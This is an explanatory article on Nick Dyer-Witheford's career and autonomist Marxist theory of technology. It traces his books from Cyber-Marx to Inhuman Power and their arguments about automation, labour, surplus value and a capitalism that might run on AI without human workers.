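# Nick Dyer-Witheford's career and Marxist analysis of AI

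## Who is Nick Dyer-Witheford, and what is autonomist Marxism?

Nick Dyer-Witheford is a Marxist scholar of media and technology who taught at the University of Western Ontario, in Canada, from 1997 until he retired in 2025. He writes about how computers change the relation between workers and their employers. His early work dealt with the internet and video games, and his later work increasingly with artificial intelligence. In his first book, *Cyber-Marx*, he expressed hope that workers could turn computer networks against capital, meaning money invested to make more money and, by extension, the firms and owners who invest it. Twenty years later, in *Inhuman Power*, he and two co-authors warned that AI might free capital from needing people.

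Readers go to Dyer-Witheford, who is not a computer scientist, for a theory of why firms automate and what workers can do about it. The theory comes from autonomist Marxism, a tradition that began in Italy in the 1960s and explains capitalism's development by workers' struggles rather than by capital's own plans. Other writers on AI think along similar lines. The philosopher Pasquinelli (2026), for instance, reads AI as the latest stage in a long contest between capital's drive to automate and labour's resistance to exploitation. Dyer-Witheford's *Cyber-Marx* has been a standard text in media studies for 25 years, according to his own faculty in FIMS News' *Cyber-Marx celebrates 25 years since publication* (2025).

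### Career and books

That faculty is Western's Faculty of Information and Media Studies (FIMS), whose list of retired staff gives his degrees as a BA, an MA and a PhD from Simon Fraser University in British Columbia. His doctoral thesis is very probably *The contest for general intellect*, a 1996 Simon Fraser PhD subtitled "cycles and circuits of struggle in high-technology capitalism". Nearly the same words had already been the title of his 1995 article in the Edinburgh socialist journal Common Sense, signed Nick Witheford, and they became the subtitle of *Cyber-Marx* (1999). The online archive E-LIS labels *Cyber-Marx* a University of Illinois PhD thesis, which looks like a confusion with the book's publisher, University of Illinois Press.

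He joined FIMS at its start in 1997 to help shape a new undergraduate programme in Media, Information and Technoculture. According to FIMS News' *Saying farewell* (2025), the programme was unique among Canadian media programmes at the time. He later served as Associate Dean and Acting Dean, and he supervised more than 20 doctoral and master's students. An early FIMS staff profile shows that his teaching was closely related to his books. An undergraduate course, "Work in a Wired World", dealt with digital technology and the balance of power between labour and capital, and in a graduate course future librarians considered how computers would affect libraries. He retired in June 2025. Western University's directory page, *Nick Witheford*, now lists him as an adjunct research professor.

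FIMS lists seven books:

| Year | Book | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | *Cyber-Marx: Cycles and Circuits of Struggle in High-Technology Capitalism* | none |
| 2003 | *Digital Play: The Interaction of Technology, Culture, and Marketing* | Stephen Kline, Greig de Peuter |
| 2009 | *Games of Empire: Global Capitalism and Video Games* | Greig de Peuter |
| 2015 | *Cyber-Proletariat: Global Labour in the Digital Vortex* | none |
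| 2019 | *Cyberwar and Revolution: Digital Subterfuge in Global Capitalism* | Svitlana Matviyenko |
| 2019 | *Inhuman Power: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Capitalism* | Atle Mikkola Kjøsen, James Steinhoff |
| 2025 | *Cybernetic Circulation Complex: Big Tech and Planetary Crisis* | Alessandra Mularoni |

The faculty's farewell notice counts the 2025 book as his eighth but doesn't identify the title missing from the list. He wrote only two of the seven listed books alone. Both of the books that deal most directly with AI and the technology giants are co-written, so their claims belong to his co-authors as much as to him.

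*Cyberwar and Revolution* differs a little from the rest because it covers conflict between states as well as between classes. He wrote it with Matviyenko, who had earned her doctorate at Western and moved to Simon Fraser by the time FIMS announced the book in March 2019. In *Marx, Capitalism, and Technology*, an interview with the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung shortly before the announcement, he said he expected cyberwar to produce chaotic and extremely dangerous outcomes, some of which might also set off social revolutions.

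### Why firms buy machines

In the same interview he named autonomist Marxism as the school that had shaped his thought. It starts from Marx's account of profit, which is easiest to follow in a car factory, such as the Fiat works that the Italian theorists had in mind.

Suppose a worker on the Fiat assembly line works eight hours a day, and the value she adds to the cars in the first five hours equals her day's wage. The value she adds in the other three goes to the company. Marx called this surplus value and held that it is the source of all profit. Fiat can increase it by lengthening the day to nine hours, so that four are surplus (Marx's "absolute" surplus value), or by speeding up and reorganising the line until she covers her wage in four hours ("relative" surplus value). The worker's demands for more pay, shorter hours or a slower line would reduce it. In *Autonomist Marxism and the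 Information Society* (*Capital & Class*, 1994), Dyer-Witheford argues that such demands are never just about money, since they challenge the firm's command over her time.

Marx also divided what a firm spends into constant capital (*c*), which buys machines and materials, and variable capital (*v*), which buys labour. The ratio *c*/*v* is, roughly, the organic composition of capital. In his theory, machines pass on to the product only the value they already have, and only labour adds new value. Suppose Fiat spends 60 of every 100 lire on machines and materials and 40 on wages, a ratio of 1.5. It then installs welding robots, and the split becomes 85 to 15, a ratio of about 5.7. If workers put in three surplus hours for every five paid ones, surplus value is 60% of wages. It therefore drops from 24 lire to 9, and the rate of profit, *s*/(*c* + *v*), falls from 24% to 9%.

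Marx argued that competition drives firms to automate despite the falling rate of profit. The first carmaker to automate can undersell rivals whose cars still take more labour, and it earns extra profit until they catch up. The falling rate of profit is a problem for capitalists as a whole, and they can delay it for a long time by working people harder or making machines more cheaply. The welders whom Fiat no longer needs, or needs only occasionally, join what Marx called the surplus population.

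Most economists today reject the labour theory of value behind this sum, but the distinctively Italian part of the argument depends less on that theory because it concerns power in the factory. The original current was called operaismo ("workerism"), and Raniero Panzieri wrote one of its founding essays. He found a different motive for automation in the pages of *Capital* on early machinery. Firms keep renewing their equipment, Panzieri argued, because workers can organise and strike, and machinery can be used to divide, control or replace them. On this view, the left was wrong to welcome each new technology as progress that socialism would inherit, because control of workers was already built into the design of the production line.

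Mario Tronti, another of the founders, made this into a general rule that workers struggle first and firms respond by developing new techniques and forms of organisation. Most Marxists had described capital as the active party and workers as its victims. According to the 1994 article, Tronti's argument rests on the idea that capital cannot do without labour, whereas labour, as the source of production, could in principle do without capital. That potential independence is the "autonomy" in autonomist Marxism.

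It is hard to tell from cases like Fiat how far Panzieri is right about motives. A well-organised workforce is also expensive, so a firm that only wanted to cut costs would put robots in the same plants at about the same time. In the 1970s, an oil shock and Japanese competition also gave carmakers reasons to automate that had little to do with strikes. The weaker claim, that firms choose among possible machines partly to control workers, is easier to defend than Tronti's rule that struggle drives the whole process.

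### Cycles: how a working class is made and remade

If machines can break up a workforce, its makeup before and after matters. Autonomists call this makeup class composition, which covers how jobs and technology shape a working class and how able it is to organise as a result. In the same 1995 issue of Common Sense, Ed Emery separates the technical side (who does which job, where, on what equipment) from the political side, which appears when people in those jobs begin to act together.

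Dyer-Witheford's own article in that issue follows the account of the twentieth century given by Antonio Negri, the best known of the Italian theorists. At the start of the century, industry depended on skilled craftsmen, who had power on the shop floor because they knew the work better than their managers did. They also supplied many of the leading members of the revolutionary movements. After the Russian Revolution, employers broke that power. Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" cut skilled jobs into small timed motions, and Henry Ford's assembly line set the pace of work, while governments used welfare and public spending to keep social peace.

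This created what the autonomists call the mass worker, the semi-skilled factory worker at Fiat, Renault, General Motors or Ford's British plants. These workers could not run production by themselves, as the craftsmen nearly could, but because thousands of them worked in one place, they could stop it. In the late 1960s and early 1970s they did, through strikes, sabotage and mass absenteeism. From the late 1970s companies responded with robots and with telecommunications that let them move work to cheaper places, which emptied the factories where the mass worker had been strong. Governments helped the companies by cutting welfare and restricting unions.

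Many people on the left took this for a final defeat, but the autonomists' theory implied that another round would follow. Because profit depends on wage labour, firms can break up one working class only by assembling another, with different skills and ways of resisting. The "cycles of struggle" in the *Cyber-Marx* subtitle are these rounds of composition, decomposition and recomposition. However, people who always expect a new working class can find signs of one almost anywhere, and the theory gives no date by which the recovery should have come.

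In this theory, workers can either refuse technology, by slowing or sabotaging the production line, or take it over for their own ends, as several Italian autonomists did with political pirate radio. Dyer-Witheford thought in 1994 that a left which only refused technology would end up defending jobs that were already dehumanising, and would miss the uses and pleasures that ordinary people found in computers.

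### Circuits: the factory outside the factory

The "circuits" in the subtitle come from Marx's description of how money grows. Fiat, for example, spends money on labour and materials, makes cars, sells them for more than it spent, and starts again. Marx concentrated on production and sale, and mostly passed over the work of raising workers and keeping them fed and rested. In the 1970s the feminists Mariarosa Dalla Costa and Selma James pointed out that production depends on this work too, and that it is usually done by women at home without pay.

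Tronti had already coined a term for this wider field, the "social factory", to express the idea that capital organises and draws on life outside the workplace, in homes, schools and, later, networks. Dalla Costa and James gave the term a more concrete meaning. It implied that housewives, students and the unemployed could also take part in class struggle. Autonomists wanted these groups to run their own fights and link up with one another without a party above them, and they rejected both Soviet-style state socialism and social democracy.

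The concept can be stretched until everything counts as work, a risk Dyer-Witheford has come to guard against. In the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung interview, he agrees that Facebook's users perform unwaged labour for the company, which uses what they post to sell advertising. But he compares them with an Amazon warehouse worker, whose employer tracks her every movement and can fire her for being slow. Companies monitor both, but only the warehouse worker can lose her wage as a result. He wants an analysis that connects the two without treating them as the same.

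### General intellect and immaterial labour

The last piece of the theory comes from the *Grundrisse*, notebooks that Marx filled in 1857 and 1858. In a passage on machines, he imagines production so advanced that it depends less on hours of labour than on a society's accumulated scientific and social knowledge, which he calls the "general intellect". If a Fiat plant were run by robots and a few attendants, the number of cars it made would depend little on how long the attendants worked and much more on the engineering, software, schools and laboratories behind the robots. Marx thought this would undermine capitalism from within, because capitalism pays people by the hour and, on his theory, measures value in labour time, which would no longer be a sensible measure of what gets made.

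Negri, Michael Hardt, Paolo Virno and others read the passage as a description of the computer age. Their work is known as post-operaismo, the later form of the tradition, which stresses knowledge work. In *From Formal Subsumption to General Intellect*, Vercellone argues that knowledge has always mattered to capitalism but has played a larger role since the crisis of the Fordist factory, and he asks how that changes relations between capital and labour. *Cyber-Marx* covers both the older and the newer current. In *Cyber-Proletariat*, an interview with the same title as the later book, Mueller (2015) praises *Cyber-Marx* as a summary of the two.

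The post-operaismo writers changed an important point in Marx's argument, and Dyer-Witheford followed them. Marx had located the general intellect mainly in machinery. In his early profile at FIMS, Dyer-Witheford says the decisive factor is the people needed to create, support and run the machinery, and what they are inclined to do. Their work is immaterial labour, which produces information, culture, communication or feeling rather than physical goods. At a carmaker, these people are the designers, programmers, advertising staff and those who answer customers' calls. He later applied the same concepts to his own workplace. His essay on the university describes students and academics opposing the commercialisation of the campus through digital networks that campuses had helped to develop.

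Negri drew the most hopeful conclusion. He argued that assembly-line workers could only stop the line, while people who worked with computer networks every day understood them well enough to take them over. Critics within the tradition replied that Negri exaggerated, paid too little attention to divisions among workers, especially between men and women, and favoured new struggles over old ones that were still going on. Dyer-Witheford wrote in Common Sense that he shared some of these reservations. He also noted that Negri was generalising from France, where he lived in exile and where students and workers had repeatedly revolted since 1986. Even so, he thought Negri was at least partly right that high technology could serve workers as well as their employers.

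That judgement depends on the knowledge staying in people's heads. A carmaker that needs its programmers has to bargain with them. If it can buy a machine that does the programming, the general intellect returns to equipment the company owns, where Marx first located it.

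## How did the books on computers and video games change his view of technology?

When *Cyber-Marx* came out in 1999, several popular writers, whom Dyer-Witheford called the "information revolutionaries", held that the knowledge in workers' heads had already made class conflict obsolete. The sociologist Daniel Bell had argued in 1973 that theoretical knowledge was becoming society's main source of wealth and that this would shrink the working class. Alvin Toffler, a former Marxist who wrote bestsellers about the future, added that employees in an information economy own a critical part of the means of production, namely their knowledge. On this view, programmers have no class conflict with owners because they are more or less owners themselves.

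Dyer-Witheford replied that the information age was only the latest stage of the conflict between capital and labour. He argued that companies had brought in computers largely to break up workforces that had become hard to manage. Aufheben, a Marxist magazine whose long review of the book is mostly hostile, agrees with him on this and adds two British examples, a robot drill that weakened the miners and the computerised typesetting that defeated the Fleet Street printers.

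### Machines with two possible uses

Other Marxists had answered the information revolutionaries before him, but Dyer-Witheford thought their answers were poor. Ernest Mandel, in *Late Capitalism*, described economic development as a mechanical process and left out the workers' part in it. Critics who treated new technology purely as a tool of domination made it hard to see how anyone could resist. The French Regulation School studied how capitalism might recover from the crisis of the 1970s, but Dyer-Witheford wanted to replace capitalism.

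Dyer-Witheford himself thought that employers and workers both shape machines through their conflict. Panzieri had pointed to employers' control, and Dyer-Witheford added that workers' desire for freedom from work also pushes firms to look for machines. He concluded that technology can serve either side, and that only further struggle determines which one it serves.

That is a theory of possibilities, and it gives no particular reason to expect that workers will win. The hope in *Cyber-Marx* came from his account of circuits. Marx wrote the circuit of capital as M – C … P … C′ – M′. Here M is money, C the labour and materials it buys, P production, C′ the finished goods and M′ the larger sum they sell for. In 1982 two autonomists writing in English, Peter Bell and Harry Cleaver, went round this circuit looking for the places where people could interrupt it. Dyer-Witheford summarises their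 essay in a conference paper, *The Circulation of the Common* (2006). For a company that makes phones, it would look like this:

| Stage | What the phone maker does | How people can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| M – C (labour) | Hires assembly workers | Farmers resist eviction from the land, which would force them to look for wages |
| M – C (materials) | Buys metals | Environmental campaigners block a mine |
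| P | Assembles phones | Workers strike, occupy the plant or sabotage the line |
| C′ – M′ | Sells phones | Customers steal or boycott them |

Trouble at one stage can cause trouble at another. If a fight over a mine raises the price of metal, the company may speed up the assembly line to save money, and so provoke a strike. In *Cyber-Marx*, Dyer-Witheford added two more stages, the upkeep of workers and the renewal of nature, which extended the analysis to public health, schools and ecology.

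The phone maker needs fast communication between mines, plants and shops to run this circuit. Dyer-Witheford argued that people resisting at scattered points along it can use the same communications to find one another and combine. A boycott in Toronto could then support a strike in Shenzhen. He also proposed demands that such an alliance might share, including a guaranteed income, communications networks open to everyone, and democratic control over scientific research. He thought that each would weaken the market's hold a little, and that together they would force society to organise itself on a basis other than the market.

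He was still hopeful in 2006. In the conference paper he describes a "circulation of the common", in which groups share resources and use them to create more shared resources. For example, a publicly funded university develops software, volunteers turn it into an open-source project, and a farming co-operative uses the result to plan its work. He wanted a future communism to combine shared land, public planning and networks of this kind, and he gave the networks the strategic role.

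### Aufheben's objections

According to Aufheben, Dyer-Witheford had conceded too much to the people he was attacking. He agreed with Toffler and the others that knowledge was now the crucial resource and that information technology was driving the change, then tried to rebuild Marxism around their description. The magazine blames Negri for this.

Negri held that the boundary between production and the rest of life had dissolved, so that people create value more or less everywhere. Aufheben replies, following Marx, that a bank or a supermarket chain may be very profitable, but its profits are a share of the surplus value that workers have produced somewhere else. If all activity creates value, an executive's does too, and there are no longer grounds for saying that one class exploits another. Wilkie argues similarly in *How "New" is the New Labor* that programmers who lost their jobs in the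 dot-com crash discovered that somebody else owned the code, the computers and the networks. Wilkie also classes Dyer-Witheford with the management writer Peter Drucker as a prophet of capitalism's end. This is unfair, because Dyer-Witheford insists, in a line Wilkie quotes, that "capitalism is a domination that really dominates".

Aufheben also suspects professional bias, because Dyer-Witheford gives most weight to struggles over communication, which is academics' own line of work, and ends the book with his experience of deciding what to teach. The magazine finds the transition to communism he describes remarkably smooth. It also asks why Marx's forecast about the general intellect should have come true in the 1990s, when every generation's machines look advanced at the time. It relies on George Caffentzis, another autonomist, who had pointed out that Marx returned to automation in *Capital*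 and reached a more sober view. Industries that employ many people at low wages can prop up the average rate of profit for a long time, so robots in one country may go along with more factory work in another. Aufheben notes that China's industrial workers already outnumbered the entire working population of the United States.

The argument about value will persuade only readers who accept Marx's theory. The claim about China was a stronger objection to the idea that information work was taking over, and anyone can check it. Dyer-Witheford came to accept that claim through studying video games.

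### Games of Empire

On his early staff page, Dyer-Witheford describes a book he was planning with Stephen Kline about games as the typical commodity of the information age. They planned to cover the making, marketing and playing of games in a single study of an industry that needs constant novelty and regularly exhausts its own markets. Greig de Peuter joined them, and the book came out in 2003 as *Digital Play*.

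For *Games of Empire* (2009), Dyer-Witheford and de Peuter took their framework from Hardt and Negri, who use "Empire" to mean a worldwide capitalism with "no outside", in which companies, governments, armies and media form one system of power. It draws on people as consumers and learners as well as workers. The "multitude" is their name for the people within it whose creativity and protest might produce something better. In a 2009 article, which the P2P Foundation excerpted as *Games for and against empire*, Dyer-Witheford and de Peuter explain that their version of Empire has more internal friction than Hardt and Negri's. The states that run it compete while they collaborate, under American leadership that was becoming fragile.

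The games industry is a good test of the theory of immaterial labour, because nearly everything a studio sells is information and many of its staff love the work. In *Putting Play to Work in Games of Empire*, de Peuter and Dyer-Witheford drew on interviews with Canadian developers to describe both the pleasures and the darker side of a job that promises pay for play. The darker side had become public in 2004, when the fiancée of an Electronic Arts (EA) developer, blogging anonymously as "EA Spouse", described compulsory weeks of about 85 hours without overtime pay. In the terms of the Fiat example, this is a crude form of absolute surplus value, because the hours double while the salary stays the same.

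To explain why skilled people with other options put up with these conditions, Dyer-Witheford and de Peuter point to the culture of the studios, which adopted the habits of hackers and hobbyists and treats voluntary overwork as a virtue. They also link the case to the shortage of women in the industry. Hardly anyone who looks after children can work an 85-hour week, and a developer who does work one needs somebody at home to do everything else. The blogger's pseudonym reflects this dependence on work at home, much like the one Dalla Costa and James described in the 1970s when they wrote about housework.

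EA later paid about $30 million to settle two overtime suits. In some ways, *Cyber-Marx* would lead one to expect this, because a single blog post connected employees who had been suffering separately. But the employees won only back pay, and the publishers kept control of the studios.

Players of *World of Warcraft*, an online game made by the American company Blizzard, earn virtual gold through repetitive tasks such as killing the same monsters. Some players with more money than time bought the gold with real money, and workshops in China hired young people to collect it in long shifts. These "gold farmers" used ordinary computers to do what the customers did for fun. Blizzard prohibited the trade and closed their accounts. Dyer-Witheford and de Peuter compare the company's management of its players to a government's management of a population, and they connect the gold farms with the migration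 from the countryside that also supplied workers to China's factories. Gold farming is immaterial labour by the usual definition, since it produces only data. But the gold farmers had none of the independence that Negri expected from people who work with networks, and their shifts were closer to assembly-line work.

The sociologist Bart Simon, in *Critical Theory, Political Economy and Game Studies*, calls the book essential reading for anyone who studies games. He most values its history of the industry, which ties the growth of a multi-billion-dollar business to the growing insecurity of its workforce. He is less satisfied with the theory, because it sorts every action into those that support Empire and those that unsettle it. He also complains that the chapters on particular games contain almost nothing about how people play them. The authors argue, for example, that Microsoft assumed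 serious players were young men and so designed the Xbox as a big black box with a complicated controller, which helped make the assumption true. Simon would give more credit to what players do with the machine. *The work of games* likewise doubts that enjoying a game turns anybody into a "neoliberal subject", roughly a person who runs her life like a business.

This is a real gap, because Dyer-Witheford and de Peuter's hopes for a multitude depend on players doing things that the designers did not intend. In 2014 many players organised themselves online for Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in gaming. In *Postscript*, Dyer-Witheford and de Peuter (2020) addressed the criticism that they had overlooked this reactionary side of the culture, but they still thought its emancipatory currents worth attention. The book's reputation has held up despite this criticism. Pelletier, Ruffino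 and colleagues (2020), in *Games of Empire, Ten Years On*, credit it with showing how useful autonomist Marxism could be for the study of digital culture.

### Down the supply chain

Dyer-Witheford's research on video games led directly to *Cyber-Proletariat* (2015). He recalls in LeftEast's *"Fuck off, Google!" Interview with Nick Dyer-Witheford* that the more he studied the industry, the more low-paid and dangerous work he found behind it.

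The phone maker's circuit depends on many kinds of workers. Miners in the Congo dig coltan, an ore needed for phone components, in a region where the trade has worsened armed conflict. Workers at Foxconn in China assemble the phones. Workers in the Philippines moderate the social media that people read on them, call-centre staff handle complaints, and developers in San Francisco write the apps. Discarded phones end up at toxic e-waste sites. The programmers in whom Negri had placed his hopes are a small group near the top of this chain.

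Dyer-Witheford argues that forty years of restructuring have split the workforce into rising professionals and a much larger number in insecure, badly paid jobs. He said in the interview *Nick Dyer-Witheford* (Pencolé, 2018) that official American job forecasts to 2024 supported this. Software developers were among the fastest-growing and best-paid occupations, but home care, food service and shop work would add far more jobs at far lower pay. Some post-operaismo writers would count a care worker as an immaterial labourer because she produces feeling, but he says it takes "extreme intellectual gymnastics" to fit her conditions into that category.

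Some professionals are also falling into the lower group. A man with a doctorate from Dyer-Witheford's own programme wrote to him desperate for work, while supporting his family as a farm labourer. Dyer-Witheford thinks this insecurity could give a fast-food worker, a game tester and a part-time university marker something in common. He is careful not to promise much, though. He gives the example of Britain, where students revolted against austerity around the time of the 2011 riots in poor city districts, but the two groups hardly met and often distrusted each other.

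The surplus population is lower still. Marx also called it an "industrial reserve army" because firms hire from it in booms and send people back to it in slumps. After the 2008 crash Endnotes, a Marxist collective based in Britain, argued that some of these people may never be hired again, and that their number grows from one business cycle to the next as production becomes more automated. Dyer-Witheford described his own work to LeftEast as the technological side of that analysis. In his version, automation reduces the need for labour, global supply chains draw on cheaper labour elsewhere, and computerised finance makes money with very little labour.

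By 2018, official employment in North America was back to its level before the crash, which seemed to contradict his theory. He acknowledged this to Pencolé and suggested that gig work and other insecure jobs might be hiding the surplus. That may be right, but if high unemployment supports the theory and low unemployment doesn't count against it, the theory needs another measure, such as hours or earnings, that could show it to be wrong.

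Endnotes belongs to the communization current, whose theorists insist that workers are themselves part of capital. If the Foxconn workers win a rise, an autonomist sees labour pushing capital back, while a communization theorist notices that their wages still depend on Foxconn selling phones, which gives them a stake in the company's success and perhaps in cheap coltan. Dyer-Witheford told Mueller that he wrote *Cyber-Proletariat* partly as a conversation between the two schools. He finds autonomists chronically optimistic and communization theorists given to "a very studied melancholia". From communization theory he took the point that groups of workers can have opposed interests. He rejected its refusal to describe any steps between capitalism and communism, arguing that people won't risk much for a new society without at least a rough idea of how to get there.

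### Why he changed his mind

In the same conversation, Mueller asked him why he had become less optimistic about networks since *Cyber-Marx*. He said this was partly because companies had divided the workforce with the same technologies he once expected to unite it. He also pointed to two experiences activists had with those technologies.

One was the wave of revolts in 2011, from Tahrir Square in Cairo to Occupy Wall Street. Journalists wrote of "Facebook revolutions", a phrase he ridicules by asking how anyone stormed the Bastille without Mark Zuckerberg. He thinks phones and social media, together with economic crisis, helped the protests spread. But he told Pencolé that the protests spread faster than the anti-capitalists in them could organise, and went "up like a rocket down like a stick". In his account, better-placed reactionary forces, such as the Muslim Brotherhood in Egypt and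 the far right in Ukraine after the Maidan protests, then took advantage. He said he would fault *Cyber-Marx* for expecting too much of networks in this respect.

Speed may not have been to blame. The revolutions of 1848, which took place before the telephone, also swept across Europe and collapsed within about two years. The other experience, surveillance, provides stronger evidence. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, leaked documents that revealed how much of the world's communications the US government and its allies were collecting. Activists who use a commercial network to find allies may also be revealing those allies to the police.

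This counts against the forecast he drew from the theory of machines in *Cyber-Marx*, but it doesn't refute the theory, which allowed for either outcome. Because it allowed for both, the theory is also not much help with the next forecast, a weakness he has not really dealt with.

He criticised the category of immaterial labour more bluntly, telling Pencolé that it had come to cover everything from computer programming to pole dancing. He said its advocates had overlooked the assembly workers and miners further down the supply chain, and had overrated open-source software and the digital commons, which information companies had since largely absorbed. His remark about the commons undercuts much of his own 2006 paper. His point about supply chains is close to Aufheben's earlier complaint, though he doesn't mention the magazine. He had also stopped imagining a smooth transition out of capitalism,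 and warned Mueller that any transition would probably involve a long and massive social crisis.

He gave less ground on value. He told LeftEast that we live in a "twilight zone" in which the labour theory of value is neither completely true nor completely false, an answer unlikely to have satisfied Aufheben. He still used the passage from the *Grundrisse* as a guide to where automation leads, but he no longer trusted its optimistic conclusion. In *Cyber-Marx*, the shrinking need for labour undermines the wage system and prepares the way for communism. By 2018 he was describing workers who build robots and networks as working themselves out of a job. He told Pencolé that this might still end capitalism, but that it "might also terminate in liquidation of the human".

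## What does Inhuman Power argue about AI?

*Inhuman Power* grew out of a panel at an April 2017 conference at Hofstra University marking 150 years of Marx's *Capital*. Dyer-Witheford supervised the doctoral theses of both his co-authors. One of them, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen, had finished the year before the panel. In *Capital's Media*, Kjøsen (2016) writes that he chose Western after reading *Cyber-Marx*, and that the highlight of his graduate career was "Do Androids Dream of Surplus-Value?", a paper he wrote for one of Dyer-Witheford's courses. The third chapter of *Inhuman Power* deals with much the same question as that paper.

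James Steinhoff was still a student when the book came out in June 2019. For his thesis, *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour* (Steinhoff, 2019), he interviewed workers and managers in the AI industry to see whether they had the independence that Negri's school expected of immaterial labourers. He found that they remained under their employers' control and concluded that the school "mistakes obsolescence for autonomy".

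The title *Inhuman Power* comes from Marx's 1844 manuscripts, where he predicted that "finally an inhuman power rules over everything". He was describing workers who had lost control over what they made, how they made it and how they related to one another. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) argue that AI would complete this loss, because the market system would then run by itself. They call the result "autonomous capital".

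### Between the sceptics and the accelerationists

The book opposes two views common on the left. One is that AI is mostly hype. In "The Automation Charade" (2018), for instance, the writer Astra Taylor pointed to the people who still do much of the work behind supposedly automatic systems. According to Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, the three authors agree that employers use talk of robots to intimidate workers, but think critics like Taylor underrate what the machines can do.

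The other view is left accelerationism, which holds that the left should speed up automation and use it to leave capitalism behind. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, Paul Mason and Aaron Bastani all wrote books arguing for versions of this. In DigiLabour's *Dyer-Witheford*, an interview from August 2019, Dyer-Witheford says that accelerationists can quote Marx at his most optimistic, but leave out what he wrote about machinery as a means of domination. He adds that he himself helped spread the hope that workers could take over computer networks, so "a certain amount of auto-critique is in order!" He also stresses that he is giving his own reading of *Inhuman Power*, which his co-authors might describe differently.

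Dyer-Witheford and his two co-authors hold that nobody can know how far AI will go, rather than looking for a midpoint between these views. They think this uncertainty should produce "political vertigo". They call the present stage "actually-existing AI-capitalism", after "actually-existing socialism", which people on the left once used for the Soviet bloc. The name is also a warning to enthusiasts, since that system collapsed. Their position is hard to prove wrong because it allows for AI to stall, transform capitalism or end it, but the three main chapters make more definite claims.

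### The new electricity

The first chapter starts from Andrew Ng's 2016 remark that AI is "the new electricity". Ng had led AI research at Google and Baidu. Inhuman Power connects his remark with Marx's idea of general conditions of production, the infrastructure that all businesses in a period rely on. Industrial firms needed railways and the telegraph, and later electric power, whatever they made. If AI becomes part of this infrastructure, a furniture shop will rent its customer service, stock forecasts and advertising from a cloud company much as it buys electricity.

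Infrastructure can be "general" in this sense without being free or public. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that nineteenth-century tycoons made their fortunes by building the railways everybody needed. He expected a few companies to do the same with AI, and named Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and IBM in the United States and Baidu and Alibaba in China. They had the data centres, the large data sets and the best-paid specialists, so smaller firms would have to depend on them.

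One objection is that much AI software is open source, so anyone may use and modify it without paying. In 2006 Dyer-Witheford treated open-source projects as part of a growing commons. The 2019 book argues that technology companies now benefit from them in at least three ways: outside programmers improve the software without pay, the companies hire the best of these programmers, and users who learn the free tools become customers for the paid services. Non.copyriot's *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a long summary of the book, gives the example of Android. Google lets phone makers use the system freely, and the phones supply data that helps Google sell advertising and train its models.

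*Inhuman Power* calls this infrastructure the "means of cognition", adapting Marx's "means of production" to machines that perceive and reason. The phrase also reverses a step taken by Negri and others, who had moved the general intellect out of machinery and into people's heads. In a passage that Khreiche quotes, the book concedes that AI development still depends on data from millions of people, but says the aim of that development is to give capital "unprecedented independence from labour".

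### Building one's own replacement

In the second chapter, they follow AI through the social factory, at work and outside it. They find more cases of AI making jobs harder than of AI abolishing them. Robots at Amazon cut the time needed to process an order by about a fifth, and the people working alongside them had to keep up. Uber was able to take on more than 50,000 drivers a month in 2014 and 2015 because software managed them. Outside the workplace, similar software helped decide who got a loan, a job interview or welfare.

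The AI industry's workforce is sharply divided. In 2019 a few thousand researchers earned salaries likened to those of investment bankers, while poorly paid workers in countries such as India, Indonesia and Venezuela cleaned the data. *Inhuman Power* argues that "data scientists and data cleaners may both be working themselves out of a ...". Steinhoff devotes part of his thesis to software that was already automating steps in building machine-learning models. Such automation challenges a central claim of the older autonomist theory, that firms could break up one working class only by assembling another. If the new workers build machines that replace them, another round of struggle may not follow.

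On unemployment, *Inhuman Power* takes a position between computer scientists who expected sudden mass job losses and economists who expected new jobs to replace the old ones. It argues that a general employment crisis is quite possible, but that it would be a "slow tsunami" mixed with ordinary booms and slumps. It cites a 2017 forecast by the International Transport Forum that driverless vehicles could replace 4.4 million of the 6.4 million truck drivers in Europe and the United States.

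### Can there be profit without workers?

The third chapter is about AGI, artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. It takes the problem in the Fiat example to its limit. There, robots lowered the rate of profit because fewer workers were left to produce surplus value. Suppose now that wages and surplus value are always equal, and that firms automate until no workers are left:

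| Machines and materials (*c*) | Wages (*v*) | Surplus value (*s*) | Rate of profit, *s*/(*c* + *v*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Paying the remaining workers less would not help much. In the second row they add only 10 of new value, 5 for themselves and 5 for the firm. Even if they worked for nothing, profit would be 10 on an outlay of 95, or about 10.5%. Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes more generally that when wages are close to zero, surplus value must be too, however hard firms exploit their remaining workers.

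An individual firm can escape this. As branko2f7 explains in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, Marx thought that competition evens out profit rates between industries, so highly automated firms receive part of the surplus produced elsewhere. If the firm in the second row shares an economy with a care company that spends 20 on equipment and 80 on wages and produces a surplus of 80, the two have together invested 200 and produced a surplus of 85. If each earns the average rate of 42.5%, the automated firm makes 42.5, although its own workers produced only 5. The automated firm loses this source of profit only when there are no companies like the care company left, which is the case the third chapter considers.

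The conclusion rests on Marx's premise that machines add no value beyond their own cost. Wright, in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, gives the example of a restaurant. The cost of the oven and the cook's wage both go into the price of the meals, but the cook can keep working after she has covered her wage.

Marx thought that only people work in the full sense, because they imagine a result before producing it and can turn from one task to another. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff reply that other animals are closer to us than Marx believed, and that in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with moves people would have called creative in a human player. They don't conclude that AlphaGo was working, because it could only play Go. But they argue that an artificial general intelligence might count as labour, because it could move between jobs as people do.

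According to Non.copyriot, *Inhuman Power* rejects the quick inference that AGIs would create value because they would work and work creates value. In Marx's account, a worker is free to sell her time and has nothing else to live on. A taxi company that bought an AGI would own it as it owns a car, and the purchase would still count as constant capital (*c*). To become a worker, the AGI would have to own itself and sell its time to pay for electricity and computing power. Employers could then extract surplus value from wage-earning AGIs, and capitalism could continue without people, who would be "outdated hardware".

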